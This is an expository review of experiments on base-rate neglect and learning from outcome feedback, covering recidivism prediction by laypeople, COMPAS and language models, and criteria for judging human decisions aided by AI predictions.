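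The negative test is more revealing. A project with a negative result still has a 77% chance of success because successes are common, but someone who ignores the base rate answers 15%. Participants who had known the numbers in the original problem answered 41% on average, compared with 30% for those who had not. In the first group, 25% gave answers within five percentage points of those that ignore the base rate, compared with 47% in the second.

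The ranking of the two groups had therefore reversed. People who had used the numbers, got the wrong answer and then seen the true frequencies had a chance to learn that their method was faulty, whereas those who had only watched outcomes had no method to correct. But most people in the first group still had not learned the right method. Only 12.5% of them gave exactly the correct answers, and their average of 41% was far below 77%. In an earlier study that Esponda and colleagues describe, feedback improved people's answers to versions of the lawyer-engineer problem, but not to a different problem on which people also neglect base rates.

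### Can telling people the numbers make feedback less useful?

The average participant in the main experiment learned less from 200 outcomes when they knew the base rate and the reliability of the test. The economists found a similar effect in a voting problem that didn't involve base rates. Participants could vote for a safe payment of $6 or for an option that paid either $10 or nothing. The second option took effect only if a computer also voted for it, and the computer did so only when it would pay $10. Voting for it was therefore never worse than voting for the $6, but many people saw only a choice between a safe payment and a risky one.

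Over 99 rounds, participants saw what others had earned from each vote. At the end, 57% of those who knew the details of the problem voted for the better option, compared with 75% of those who did not. When the experimenters described the options in a more complicated way, people who knew the details were less confident in their first choice, and the two groups did about equally well, at 70% and 73%. This supports the idea that confidence in a wrong answer causes the harm, rather than the information itself.

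This finding may not apply when participants are told only the base rate. Esponda and colleagues gave participants both the base rate and the reliability of the test, and the most common wrong answer was to repeat the reliability figure. A participant who reads a detailed description of a defendant has no such figure to repeat. Stating only the base rate might therefore do less harm, or it might lead people to copy the base rate with too much confidence, as 8% of the informed students did in the first round. The experiment had no group that was given only the base rate, so it cannot show which would happen.

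Withholding the numbers also has drawbacks. People have to guess until they have seen enough cases, and those who started without the numbers did worse on the final problem. If an experimenter wants participants to know the base rate and also learn from outcomes, the results support warning them when their first answers are wrong or summarising past cases for them.

### Kind and wicked environments

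All of these experiments gave people an unusually good opportunity to learn. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such an environment "kind", meaning that people's experience represents the world accurately. In a "wicked" environment, their experience is unrepresentative or misleading, so they can learn the wrong lesson. Schulze and Hertwig use this distinction to explain why experience does not always improve judgement. They cite evidence that people are good at registering how often things happen but often fail to ask how the cases they see were selected.

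The same environment can be kind for one question and wicked for another. Suppose a doctor in the mammography problem orders further examinations only for the 103 women in 1,000 who test positive. The doctor sees 8 cancers and can learn the correct chance of cancer after a positive test, 7.8%. But the doctor never learns of the two cancers the test missed, and would greatly overestimate the 1% base rate if they took 7.8% as the share of all women who have cancer.

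People's own decisions can hide outcomes in the same way. In the voting experiment, someone who always voted for the safe option and saw only their own earnings would have received $6 every time and learned nothing about the alternative. Esponda and colleagues avoided this by showing everyone the results of both votes. Courts cannot easily do the same, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail does not learn what that person would have done if released.

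An experimenter can also create a wicked environment by accident. If police later rearrested half of the defendants in an experiment, participants who learn well from the outcomes will learn a base rate of 50%, even if the real one is 11%. Their estimates will suit the experiment but be much too high outside it.

People can learn little from even an unbiased sample if the outcome is rare. If something happens in 1 case in 1,000, a person who sees 100 cases has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Feedback is also less useful when it arrives long after the judgement, or when the frequencies change before people have learned them.

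Learning from outcomes is also harder when the cases are detailed descriptions of real people, as in experiments on predicting recidivism. The student who saw 59 positive tests saw the same evidence each time, but two defendants rarely have the same age, charge and criminal history. Participants therefore cannot rely on remembering how often the outcome followed a particular description. They have to work out which details matter, and participants in Gluck and Bower's experiment misjudged a single symptom even after 250 cases.

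The overall base rate is easier to learn, because every case provides information about it, but a short experiment may still give a poor estimate. If the true rate is 11%, a random set of 50 defendants will usually include between 1 and 10 who were rearrested. Even a participant who remembers every outcome could therefore estimate the base rate at anywhere from 2% to 20%.

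## What happened when people predicted real outcomes with and without feedback?

The base rate affects how much outcome feedback helps people predict what real defendants will do. People do almost as well without feedback as with it when police rearrest about half of the defendants. But when police rearrest only about one in nine, feedback can raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even if people already know the base rate.

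### Can untrained people match a risk score?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it as one of the most widely used tools of its kind in the United States. COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents have ever been to prison, to produce a score from 1 to 10. One version predicts any new offence, and another predicts violent ones. The owner does not publish the formula, but according to *Man and machine* (2026), attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it roughly adds up weighted risk factors.

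Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right and how accurate they had been so far.

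The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A formula with only two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that commentators have since cited the study as evidence that tools like COMPAS are no more accurate than laypeople. If that were true in general, courts would have little reason to hear experts testify about risk.

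But the study was a poor test of whether people use base rates. Police rearrested 48% of these defendants, and ignoring a base rate that close to one half hardly changes anyone's answers.

### The same defendants and a rarer outcome

Lin and colleagues suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained only a few details, all of them useful. Participants also received immediate feedback, and the base rate was close to one half. To test how much these conditions mattered, Lin and colleagues ran four experiments with 645 participants in total, each of whom judged 50 people.

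Two of the experiments used the same 1,000 defendants as Dressel and Farid. In one, participants predicted any rearrest within two years (base rate 48%), and in the other, they predicted only rearrest for a violent crime (base rate 11%). The other two experiments used records from a different risk tool, the LSI-R. In one, 29% of people were rearrested, and in the other, 9% were sent back to prison or jail.

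Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants within each experiment to receive feedback or no feedback. Participants estimated risk by choosing one of six broad ranges and then one of five figures within it. They received $1 plus a bonus of up to $5 based on the Brier score. The researchers counted every estimate above 50% as a "yes".

The table shows accuracy in the two experiments with the Broward County defendants. The last column shows the accuracy of a statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same information participants saw.

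| Outcome | Always "no" | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (48%) | 52% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent rearrest (11%) | 89% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Feedback added only two points in the first row, which reproduces Dressel and Farid's result, and 23 points in the second. In the second row, people who received feedback still did worse than someone who answered "no" every time, and COMPAS only equalled that strategy.

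We can estimate how often people without feedback must have predicted a violent rearrest. Let y be the share of defendants who get a "yes", and h the share of rearrested defendants who get one. With a base rate of 11%,

accuracy = 0.89 − y + 0.22 × h

If participants could not tell the two kinds of defendant apart, h would equal y, and they would have to answer "yes" for 37% of defendants to be 60% accurate. If they correctly identified every defendant who was rearrested, h would be 1 and they would have to answer "yes" for 51%. So unless they did worse than chance, they predicted a violent rearrest for between 37% and 51% of defendants, more than three times the true rate.

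The two LSI-R experiments had similar results. People overestimated the risk and were less accurate than both the LSI-R and the statistical models. The difference in accuracy was especially large when people received no feedback.

The effect of feedback is better established than the effect of the base rate. Lin and colleagues assigned feedback at random, although the groups were small (for violent rearrest, 48 people received no feedback and 60 received it). They did not assign base rates at random. Violent crime is also more frightening than crime in general, which may have affected people's estimates separately from how rare it is.

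### What did telling people the base rate do?

Lin and colleagues repeatedly told every participant the base rate. The response scale included 12%, which was almost exactly the base rate for violent rearrest, so people who judged that outcome could have scored 89% by giving this answer for every defendant. People who received no feedback clearly did not do this often enough to match that score.

Telling people the base rate was therefore not enough to make their predictions accurate. But the experiment cannot show how much it helped, because nobody judged the defendants without knowing the base rate. Without this information, accuracy might also have been 60%, or much lower.

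In *Impact of base rate information on estimated risk of recidivism*, Takahashi (2024) asked 400 people in Japan to estimate how likely a sex offender was to reoffend after leaving prison. Beforehand, one group learned the national recidivism rate for sex offenders, which was 17%, and the other did not. The average estimate was 33.8% in the group that learned the rate and 54.4% in the other group.

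Stating the base rate removed a little over half of the overestimate, but people who had just read the correct figure, 17%, still gave an average answer about twice as high. People with more punitive attitudes to crime gave higher estimates, as did more confident people. The average may also combine different kinds of answers, since it would have been the same if half the group had copied the 17% and the other half had answered about 51%.

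*Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople and Experts* (2026) reports that experts also benefit from being told the base rate. If a stated base rate similarly helped Lin and colleagues' participants, their estimates would have been even less accurate without it. This is only a guess, because Takahashi's participants did not judge a long series of individual defendants.

### What did people learn from the feedback?

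For people who received feedback, Lin and colleagues measured accuracy using only the last ten of their 50 answers. People had seen few outcomes when they gave their early answers, so averaging all 50 would have understated what feedback can achieve. Before the last ten defendants, people judging violent rearrest had seen 40 outcomes, of which only four or five on average were rearrests.

This choice could exaggerate the benefit of feedback if people improved through practice alone, because the figures for the group without feedback included early answers. However, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy improved only among people who received feedback.

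Participants who received feedback also became less likely to predict that a defendant would reoffend, which alone could explain the improvement. According to the formula above, someone who cannot tell the two kinds of defendant apart at all would raise their accuracy from 60% to 83% by answering "yes" for 8% of defendants instead of 37%. Participants may therefore have learned that violent rearrest is rare without learning anything about which defendants are more dangerous.

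The way to find out would be to compare how well people ranked defendants with and without feedback, but Lin and colleagues analysed rankings only for people without it. The AUC compares all of a person's estimates with each other, which makes sense only if 40% means the same thing throughout the session. Suppose someone always gives riskier defendants an estimate 20 points higher, but lowers all their estimates as they learn the base rate:

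| | Defendant who is not rearrested | Defendant who is rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 50% | 70% |
| Late in the session | 10% | 30% |

This person ranks the two defendants correctly both early and late. But learning the base rate lowers the person's estimates, so the late defendant who is rearrested gets a lower estimate than the early one who is not. One of the four possible comparisons is therefore wrong, which reduces the AUC from 1 to 0.75 and makes the person look worse at ranking.

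Using only the last ten answers would not solve this problem when the outcome is rare. With a base rate of 11%, about 31% of participants would see no rearrested defendants in their last ten cases, and the AUC cannot be calculated without at least one.

Participants who received no feedback often ranked cases poorly. In the LSI-R experiments, some participants read descriptions with ten additional risk factors, such as employment and drug use. In the experiment with the 9% base rate, the half of cases they ranked riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, compared with an average of 50% for a half chosen at random. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the statistical model.

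The additional details improved the model's rankings but hardly changed people's. The details barely improved the model's yes-or-no accuracy, because so few of the people being assessed had a risk above 50% that the best prediction was almost always "no". An experiment that recorded only yes-or-no accuracy at such a low base rate would have missed most of the difference between people and the model.

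Judges may never find out what happens to the people they sentence or release on bail. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates and later tell them what happened. They expect this to correct a tendency to predict too many rearrests, but think improving how judges rank defendants could be harder.

Farid objected to this part of the argument, telling Scientific American that Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback "a little too literally", because judges, prosecutors and probation officers gather a lot of information about people over the years. On this view, feedback gave the online participants a rough substitute for professional experience. But experience can correct an overestimate only if people learn the outcomes, and judges are much more likely to hear about a released defendant who is arrested again than about one who stays out of trouble.

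### Fourteen cases with feedback

Some researchers have used feedback to prepare people for a different task. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) studied how people respond to an algorithm's risk estimates. They had 531 people on Mechanical Turk each judge 40 offenders from Pennsylvania, where police had rearrested 42% within three years. For the first 14 offenders, participants worked alone and learned the outcome after each answer. The feedback stopped before the algorithm's estimates appeared.

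Fogliato and colleagues included these opening cases to make people comfortable with the task and to make base-rate neglect less likely. They also told participants in the instructions that the base rate was 42% and that the offenders were a representative sample. For each offender, participants used a slider to estimate the risk from 0% to 100%, then made a separate yes-or-no prediction.

Over the whole survey, participants' average risk estimate was 50.4%, about eight points too high, and 59.2% of their yes-or-no predictions were for rearrest. The algorithm's average estimate was 42%, and it predicted rearrest for 29.5% of offenders.

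These figures don't show whether feedback helped, because everyone received it. Accuracy was almost the same in the first seven cases (57.7%) as in the next seven (57.3%). Always answering "no" would have scored 58%. But learning the base rate could have raised accuracy only a little, because the base rate was fairly close to one half. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with a base rate of 48%, feedback raised accuracy by only two percentage points, even after 40 cases.

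Fourteen outcomes also give a poor estimate of a base rate. With a true rate of 42%, a participant would usually see three to nine rearrests, or 21% to 64% of the cases. The 42% in the instructions was much more reliable than any estimate a participant could make from these outcomes. Feedback could still help if people trust what they see more than what they read, but testing this would require a group that read the same instructions and received no feedback.

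### Is it neglect to answer "40%" and "yes"?

An average estimate of 50% can be consistent with a "yes" rate of 59%. For example, someone who gives 59 offenders a 60% risk and 41 offenders a 36% risk has an average estimate of 50%, and should answer "yes" 59 times. To find inconsistency, we have to compare each participant's two answers about the same offender.

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants who had seen the algorithm's estimate predicted rearrest 26% of the time when they put the risk below 50%, and predicted no rearrest 9% of the time when they put it above 50%. The researchers report a very similar pattern for answers given without the algorithm's estimate. The table shows the answers near the middle of the scale for participants who had seen it.

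| Participant's risk estimate | Share who predicted rearrest | Share if everyone used a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 49% | 44% | 0% |
| Exactly 50% | 76% | Any share |
| 51% to 60% | 91% | 100% |

People leaned towards predicting rearrest on both sides of the threshold. The top row resembles the probability matching that Gluck and Bower found, but matching would give between 51% and 60% in the bottom row, where the actual figure was 91%.

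This gap is separate from base-rate neglect. The base rate matters when a person estimates a risk, but turning the estimate into a yes or no requires only a threshold. Someone could combine the base rate and the evidence perfectly, arrive at 40%, and still answer "yes", so the gap can occur without neglect. Someone else could ignore an 11% base rate, arrive at 75% instead of 27%, and show no gap, because answering "yes" fits that estimate.

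The estimates are a better test for neglect, and they were about eight points too high on average. Ignoring the base rate could cause an error of this size, since someone who started from even odds instead of the 42% base rate would say 50% when the correct estimate was 42%. But people who were unsure and left the slider near the middle would also average about 50%.

Participants had a financial reason to make their yes-or-no predictions match their risk estimates. In the part of the survey with the algorithm, Fogliato and colleagues paid up to 20 cents per offender, scoring the yes-or-no prediction for about half of the offenders and the risk estimate for the rest. Someone who believed the risk was 40% could expect to earn an average of 8 cents from a scored "yes" and 12 cents from a scored "no". Only about a third of participants always predicted "yes" when their estimate was above 50%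 and "no" when it was below.

Fogliato and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- Some people may not have realised that 50% was the most profitable threshold.
- Some may have thought that missing a future rearrest was worse than a false alarm, despite the equal payment.
- Some may have answered carelessly. The median time per judgement was only 10 seconds, and inconsistent answers were more common among the fastest.
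- Some may have misunderstood the slider, although Fogliato and colleagues think this is unlikely because sliders are familiar and the instructions were clear.

A greater fear of missing a rearrest would explain a threshold below 50%, but most participants did not have a fixed threshold. This fear might also be expected to produce more "yes" answers for people charged with serious crimes, but among offenders with similar criminal records, each step up an official scale of seriousness raised the odds that a participant predicted rearrest by only 5%. The same step raised the odds that a judge had imprisoned the offender by 63%. Judges were choosing a punishment, which depends on more than the risk of rearrest, so this comparison is also a reason not to treat participants' predictions as a model of judges' decisions.

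The bonus does not seem to have caused the gap either. In a pilot study, 50 people received a flat $10 and estimated risk using ten ranges instead of 100 points. They still predicted rearrest for about a quarter of the offenders whose risk they put at 50% or lower.

The gap affects how we should read the earlier results, because Lin and colleagues derived binary predictions from risk estimates instead of asking for them. Fogliato and colleagues tried the same conversion on their own data and compared the results with participants' actual predictions.

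| | Converted from risk estimates | Participants' own binary predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 58% |
| False positives, as a share of offenders not rearrested | 41% | 49% |
| False negatives, as a share of offenders rearrested | 40% | 32% |

With a base rate of 42%, the additional false positives and the avoided false negatives nearly cancel out. With a base rate of 11%, eight times as many defendants could become false positives as false negatives, so the same changes in error rates would lower accuracy by six to seven points. If Lin and colleagues had asked for a yes or no, their accuracy figure of 60% for violent rearrest without feedback might therefore have been closer to 53%.

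Researchers still use the binary predictions from these studies to test ways of combining human judgement with algorithms. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses Dressel and Farid's data, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses Fogliato and colleagues' data without the risk estimates. If people predict rearrest more often than they believe it will happen, this tendency also affects the results of these tests.

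### Language models and the same defendants

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked three language models released that year, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, to predict rearrest for Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. The models received the same descriptions and question as the human participants. All three predicted rearrest for more than 47.6% of the defendants, the share who were actually rearrested. The majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant predicted rearrest for close to 47.6%.

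This is not good evidence that the models neglected base rates more than people do. The human participants had received feedback after every answer, whereas the models had no examples and no stated base rate. Majority voting also removes some individual errors. A closer comparison would give a model the outcomes of earlier cases before each new one, or use people who had received no feedback.

The models' predictions matched those of the human majority for 83% to 87% of defendants and those of COMPAS for 60% to 67%. When Mallari and colleagues added the COMPAS score to the prompt, the models became more accurate and predicted rearrest less often than it happened.

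Even adding a blank placeholder photo generally reduced the number of predicted rearrests. Mallari and colleagues attribute this to the presence of an image, but the prompts with photos also described the model as a judge, which could have caused the change. In either case, the share of "yes" answers depended on features of the prompt unrelated to how common rearrest was.

More recently, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve predictions of recidivism beyond what a defendant's recorded details provided. It did not in data on defendants assigned to different judges. The recorded details, including criminal history, hardly predicted recidivism in those data either, so the model had little useful information.

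## When may an experiment conclude that people neglected the base rate?

An experiment can show that people's answers were wrong without showing that they reasoned badly. If nobody told them how common the outcome was, their answers may have been the best possible with the information they had. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) propose that researchers call a decision biased only if an ideal reasoner with the participants' information could have worked out the best decision.

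Under this criterion, how well people judged depends on what they knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has decided well, even if the day stays dry.

### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, using an AI model's predictions of delays. An ideal reasoner needs to know five things to work out the best decision.

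| Part | In the flight study | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The possible states of the world | The flight is delayed or on time | θ |
| The signal, meaning what the participant sees | The flight's details and the model's prediction | v |
| The joint distribution, meaning how often each signal occurs together with each state | For example, how many flights are both predicted to be late and late | π(v, θ) |
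| The possible actions | Book or don't book | a |
| The scoring rule, meaning what each action earns in each state | For example, a loss of 50 cents for booking a delayed flight | S(a, θ) |

The joint distribution contains the base rate. Suppose the model predicts a delay for 26% of flights, of which 8% turn out late and 18% on time (as shares of all flights). It predicts no delay for the other 74%, of which 2% turn out late and 72% on time. The base rate of delays is 8% plus 2%, or 10%. If the model predicts a delay, the probability of one is 8 / (8 + 18), or 31%. In symbols, the base rate p and the posterior probability q are

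p(θ) = sum of π(v, θ) over all signals v

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / p(v)

where p(v) is the share of all flights with that signal. The ideal reasoner then chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of q(θ) × S(a, θ) over the possible states.

The best action also depends on the scoring rule. In one version of the study, participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down one that is on time. They should book if the probability of a delay is below 50%. In another version, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late, while turning it down loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. Participants should then book only if the probability of a delay is below about 36%. A flight with a 40% chance of delay is worth booking only under the first rule, so researchers who pay participants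 by one rule and grade their decisions by the other will count some good decisions as errors.

### Two delay rates and two right answers

In the version with the $10, participants see the model's prediction for each flight and "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know the model is right about 80% of the flights in the study, but not how often flights are delayed. Some also see an explanation of each prediction. The imaginary researchers find that these participants follow the model more often when it is wrong, and conclude that explanations make people rely on AI too much.

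The table shows why this conclusion doesn't follow, using two sets of 1,000 flights with different delay rates. For simplicity, the model shows 80% confidence for every flight and is equally good at recognising delayed and punctual flights.

| | 10% of flights delayed | 40% of flights delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flights for which the model predicts a delay | 80 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| Punctual flights for which the model predicts a delay | 180 of 900 | 120 of 600 |
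| Correct predictions | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Chance of a delay if the model predicts one | 80 of 260, or 31% | 320 of 440, or 73% |
| Average loss from booking such a flight | 15 cents | 36 cents |
| Average loss from turning it down | 35 cents | 14 cents |

Participants should book the flight in one column and turn it down in the other, but what they know is true in both. Even an ideal reasoner could not tell which column applies, so the researchers cannot fault participants for choosing wrongly.

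If a confidence score of 80% meant that 80% of such "delay" predictions come true, participants would have the posterior probability and would not need the base rate. But the score could also be the model's average accuracy across all flights. With a 10% delay rate, the model is then correct for about 97% of the flights it predicts will be on time and 31% of those it predicts will be late. Participants cannot tell from the phrase "the model's confidence in its prediction" which meaning applies. Hullman and colleagues suggest stating the probability that this particular prediction is correct. Experimenters could instead describe the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes, for example by showing participants both for a sample of past flights.

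### Four sources of loss

If participants do have enough information, researchers can ask where the participants' decisions went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss, meaning reasons people score lower than an ideal reasoner. The table applies them to a flight that is predicted to be delayed, when the true delay rate is 10%. An ideal reasoner would put the risk of delay at 31% and book the flight.

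| Source of loss | Example | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior loss: starting from the wrong base rate | Assumes that 40% of flights are delayed | 73% | Don't book |
| Receiver loss: misreading the signal | Reads the model's 80% as 95% | 68% | Don't book |
| Updating loss: combining the base rate and the signal wrongly | Knows the 10% but ignores it | 80% | Don't book |
| Optimization loss: choosing the wrong action for one's own beliefs | Works out 31% but refuses any flight with a predicted delay | 31% | Don't book |

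All four people make the same mistake and lose the same 19 cents on average, but only the one who ignores a known base rate shows base-rate neglect. The person who assumes a 40% delay rate may be reasoning correctly from a bad guess, and can hardly be blamed for that guess if the experimenter withheld the actual rate.

Telling people the base rate doesn't guarantee that they believe it. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that participants in the lawyer-engineer experiment had some reason to doubt that the descriptions were drawn at random. Someone who ignores a stated base rate because they think it doesn't apply to these cases has a prior loss, even though their answer looks like neglect. An experimenter can separate the losses better by asking participants what they think the base rate is, then how likely the outcome is in this case, and then what they would do. The people in Fogliato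 and colleagues' study who estimated a 40% risk of rearrest but still predicted it had an optimization loss, at least under the payment rule.

Participants may also have misunderstood the task, which can increase any of the four losses. Hullman and colleagues therefore regard every test for a particular bias as also a test of whether people understood the instructions. They leave open how to measure each loss reliably.

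In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured participants' starting estimates rather than guessing them. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs and asked how likely the person in each was to be over 21, both before and after an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". About half of the participants learned that the AI recognises 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. An "over" recommendation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 83/30, or about 2.8. Participants whose first estimate was 10% or lower started at 2.5% on average. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, an "over" recommendation should move someone from 2.5% to about 7%, but these participants' average rose to 32%.

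What looks like severe neglect of the starting estimate may have other explanations. The figures include people who did not know the AI's accuracy, and others may have realised that their first estimate was too extreme. Kovach and colleagues do not call the result a bias. They point out that there is no single Bayesian answer to compare people with when they don't know how a recommendation is produced, and they test which of several models best describes the changes in people's estimates.

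### How many studies meet the criterion?

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from an earlier survey. In 39 of them, participants did tasks with a right answer, and the researchers in all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
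| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The published description was too vague to tell | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies (26%) met the criterion in at least one condition. Another 64% clearly failed, or 74% if the four unclear studies are counted as failures. Jessica Hullman (2024), *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, reported that 6 of 35 (17%) met it. The published figure is higher mainly because it includes studies that met the criterion in only some conditions, and it would be 18% without them.

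Another problem was that only 7 of the 39 studies evaluated answers by the scoring rule they had used to pay participants, and 14 paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers.

Two studies from the previous section were in the sample. Hullman and colleagues could not tell whether Lin and colleagues had given participants enough information. They excluded Dressel and Farid's study, perhaps because its aim was descriptive. The blog post uses that term for measuring how well people guess what happened to defendants in the COMPAS data.

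Some experimenters go further than withholding information and tell participants something false. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, criticises a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted, with advice from an AI, whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases in which it was. In the main part of the first experiment, they reversed some of its predictions, reducing its accuracy to 58%. They then described people's tendency to follow the wrong predictions as "anchoring bias". Collins replies that it is reasonable to trust an adviser that people have been told, and shown, is 85% accurate. An ideal reasoner would have made many of the same errors, at least until there was evidence that the AI had become less accurate.

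### Is the criterion too strict?

Some researchers leave out the base rate on purpose, because nobody tells a judge or a doctor the base rate before each decision. Hullman answers in the blog post that this does not make an experiment realistic, because judges have goals and experience that online participants lack. Participants who don't know the base rate will also each guess their own, and there is no reason to expect these guesses to resemble what judges believe. This is a convincing argument against calling the participants biased, but it does not show that results apply better to judges when participants know the base rate.

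Others argue that spelling out the task does not change what people do. Kovach and colleagues' results offer some support, since participants who knew the AI's accuracy changed their estimates much as those who did not. In an earlier post, *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, Jessica Hullman (2023) argues that the information matters even if behaviour stays the same. If participants know the goal, researchers can interpret a poor score as a failure to reach it. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether participants failed or were trying to do something else.

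The criterion also does not apply to purely descriptive research. An experimenter who randomly gives some people an AI adviser can conclude that the adviser raised accuracy, even if nobody knew the base rate. Hullman and colleagues accept this conclusion and object only if the experimenter also claims that the people without the adviser were biased.

A researcher who commented on Hullman's 2023 post raised the harder objection that we can sometimes test whether judgements are consistent without knowing the right answer. The commenter had asked people how likely it was that Greece would leave the European Union by 2020, that the United Kingdom would, that both would, and that at least one would. Whatever the true probabilities are, the first two must have the same sum as the last two.

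Researchers can find evidence of base-rate neglect without knowing the correct answer, by comparing groups given different base rates. In the lawyer-engineer experiment, even an ideal reasoner could not have found a single correct probability that Jack was an engineer. But if both groups read the descriptions in the same way, Bayes' rule fixed how far apart their odds should be. The actual difference was much smaller, which was evidence of neglect.

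We can apply a similar test to Lin and colleagues' participants, who knew that police rearrest 11% of defendants for a violent crime. People may disagree about which details indicate danger, but if they accept the 11%, they should expect their estimates to average 11% over a representative set of defendants. At most 22% of defendants can receive an estimate above 50%, because a larger share would raise the average above 11% even if everyone else received 0%. We calculated in the previous section that, unless they did worse than chance, participants without feedback gave such estimates to at least 37% of defendants.

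This is good evidence that participants gave the base rate too little weight, even though we don't know what an ideal reasoner would have said about any one defendant. It isn't conclusive, because some participants may have doubted that the defendants were typical, and others may have been surprised by how many had serious criminal records. Hullman and colleagues' criterion is therefore stricter than necessary for detecting neglect, but researchers who use a weaker test have to state and defend the assumptions that replace the missing information.

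Meeting the criterion does not make an experiment useful either. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study of election forecasts in which participants earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. Their votes do not affect the result. If the experimenter explained this and charged 25 cents for voting, the problem would have a clear best answer, which is never to vote. The study would then measure how many people were confused but reveal little about how forecasts affect voters.

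### What if participants bring their own knowledge?

Researchers need to tell participants how common delays or rearrests are, even though participants may already know a good deal about flights or crime. Otherwise, the experiment would partly measure how well their experience happens to match the data. If the study used flights from an airport with frequent delays, a traveller who usually flies from a punctual airport would score worse than one who usually flies from the delayed one, even if both reasoned equally well.

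Hullman and colleagues suggest including people's own predictions in the decision problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to do this. In their example, 200 people each predict whether police will rearrest 20 defendants, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and earn 50 cents for each correct final answer. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person's final answer follows the AI:

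reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's first answer)

They then compare people with two standards. The rational baseline is the better of two fixed strategies, always following the AI or always keeping one's first answer. The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal reasoner who decides case by case which of the two answers to use.

Suppose there are 100 disagreements, 70 about defendants with long criminal records and 30 about defendants with short ones. The AI is right in 56 of the 70 and in 4 of the 30.

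| Strategy | Times the AI is followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the AI (rational baseline) | 100 | 60 |
| Follow the AI only for long records (rational benchmark) | 70 | 82 |
| Follow the AI in 70 cases chosen at random | 70 | 54 on average |

The person who chooses at random follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal reasoner, but gets 28 fewer answers right. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, which here comes from failing to recognise when the AI is the better guide. This person has no reliance loss, which is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely.

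A common measure of over-reliance counts the wrong recommendations that someone accepts. This person accepts 28 on average, so by that measure they would seem to trust the AI too much. But the ideal reasoner accepts 14, and advising this person to follow the AI less often would lower their score further.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal reasoner would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more.

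To compare experiments, researchers can rescale scores so that the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1. The person who follows the AI at random then scores (54 − 60) / (82 − 60), or −0.27. Real participants can also score below zero. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), people placed bids after seeing a display of what competitors might bid. With every type of display, they scored below the baseline, which was the score of an ideal bidder who knew only the prior distribution of competitors' bids.

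*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a related scale, from 0% (no useful information) to 100% (all the available information). In one experiment, the AI's predictions scored about 65%, people's own decisions 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help only 30%.

A low score on such scales does not always indicate bias, because the ideal reasoner may know more than the participants did. In our example, the benchmark of 82 requires knowing that the AI does badly with short criminal records, and participants could not know this unless someone told them or they saw enough outcomes. The problem is worse when every case is different, because if researchers calculate the benchmark directly from their data, the ideal reasoner can in effect look up what happened to each defendant. Guo and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit,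 and group similar cases together to get a lower one. The distance to either limit measures how much better participants could have done with full knowledge of how the cases, the advice and the outcomes were related. Researchers can attribute it to poor reasoning only if participants had that knowledge.

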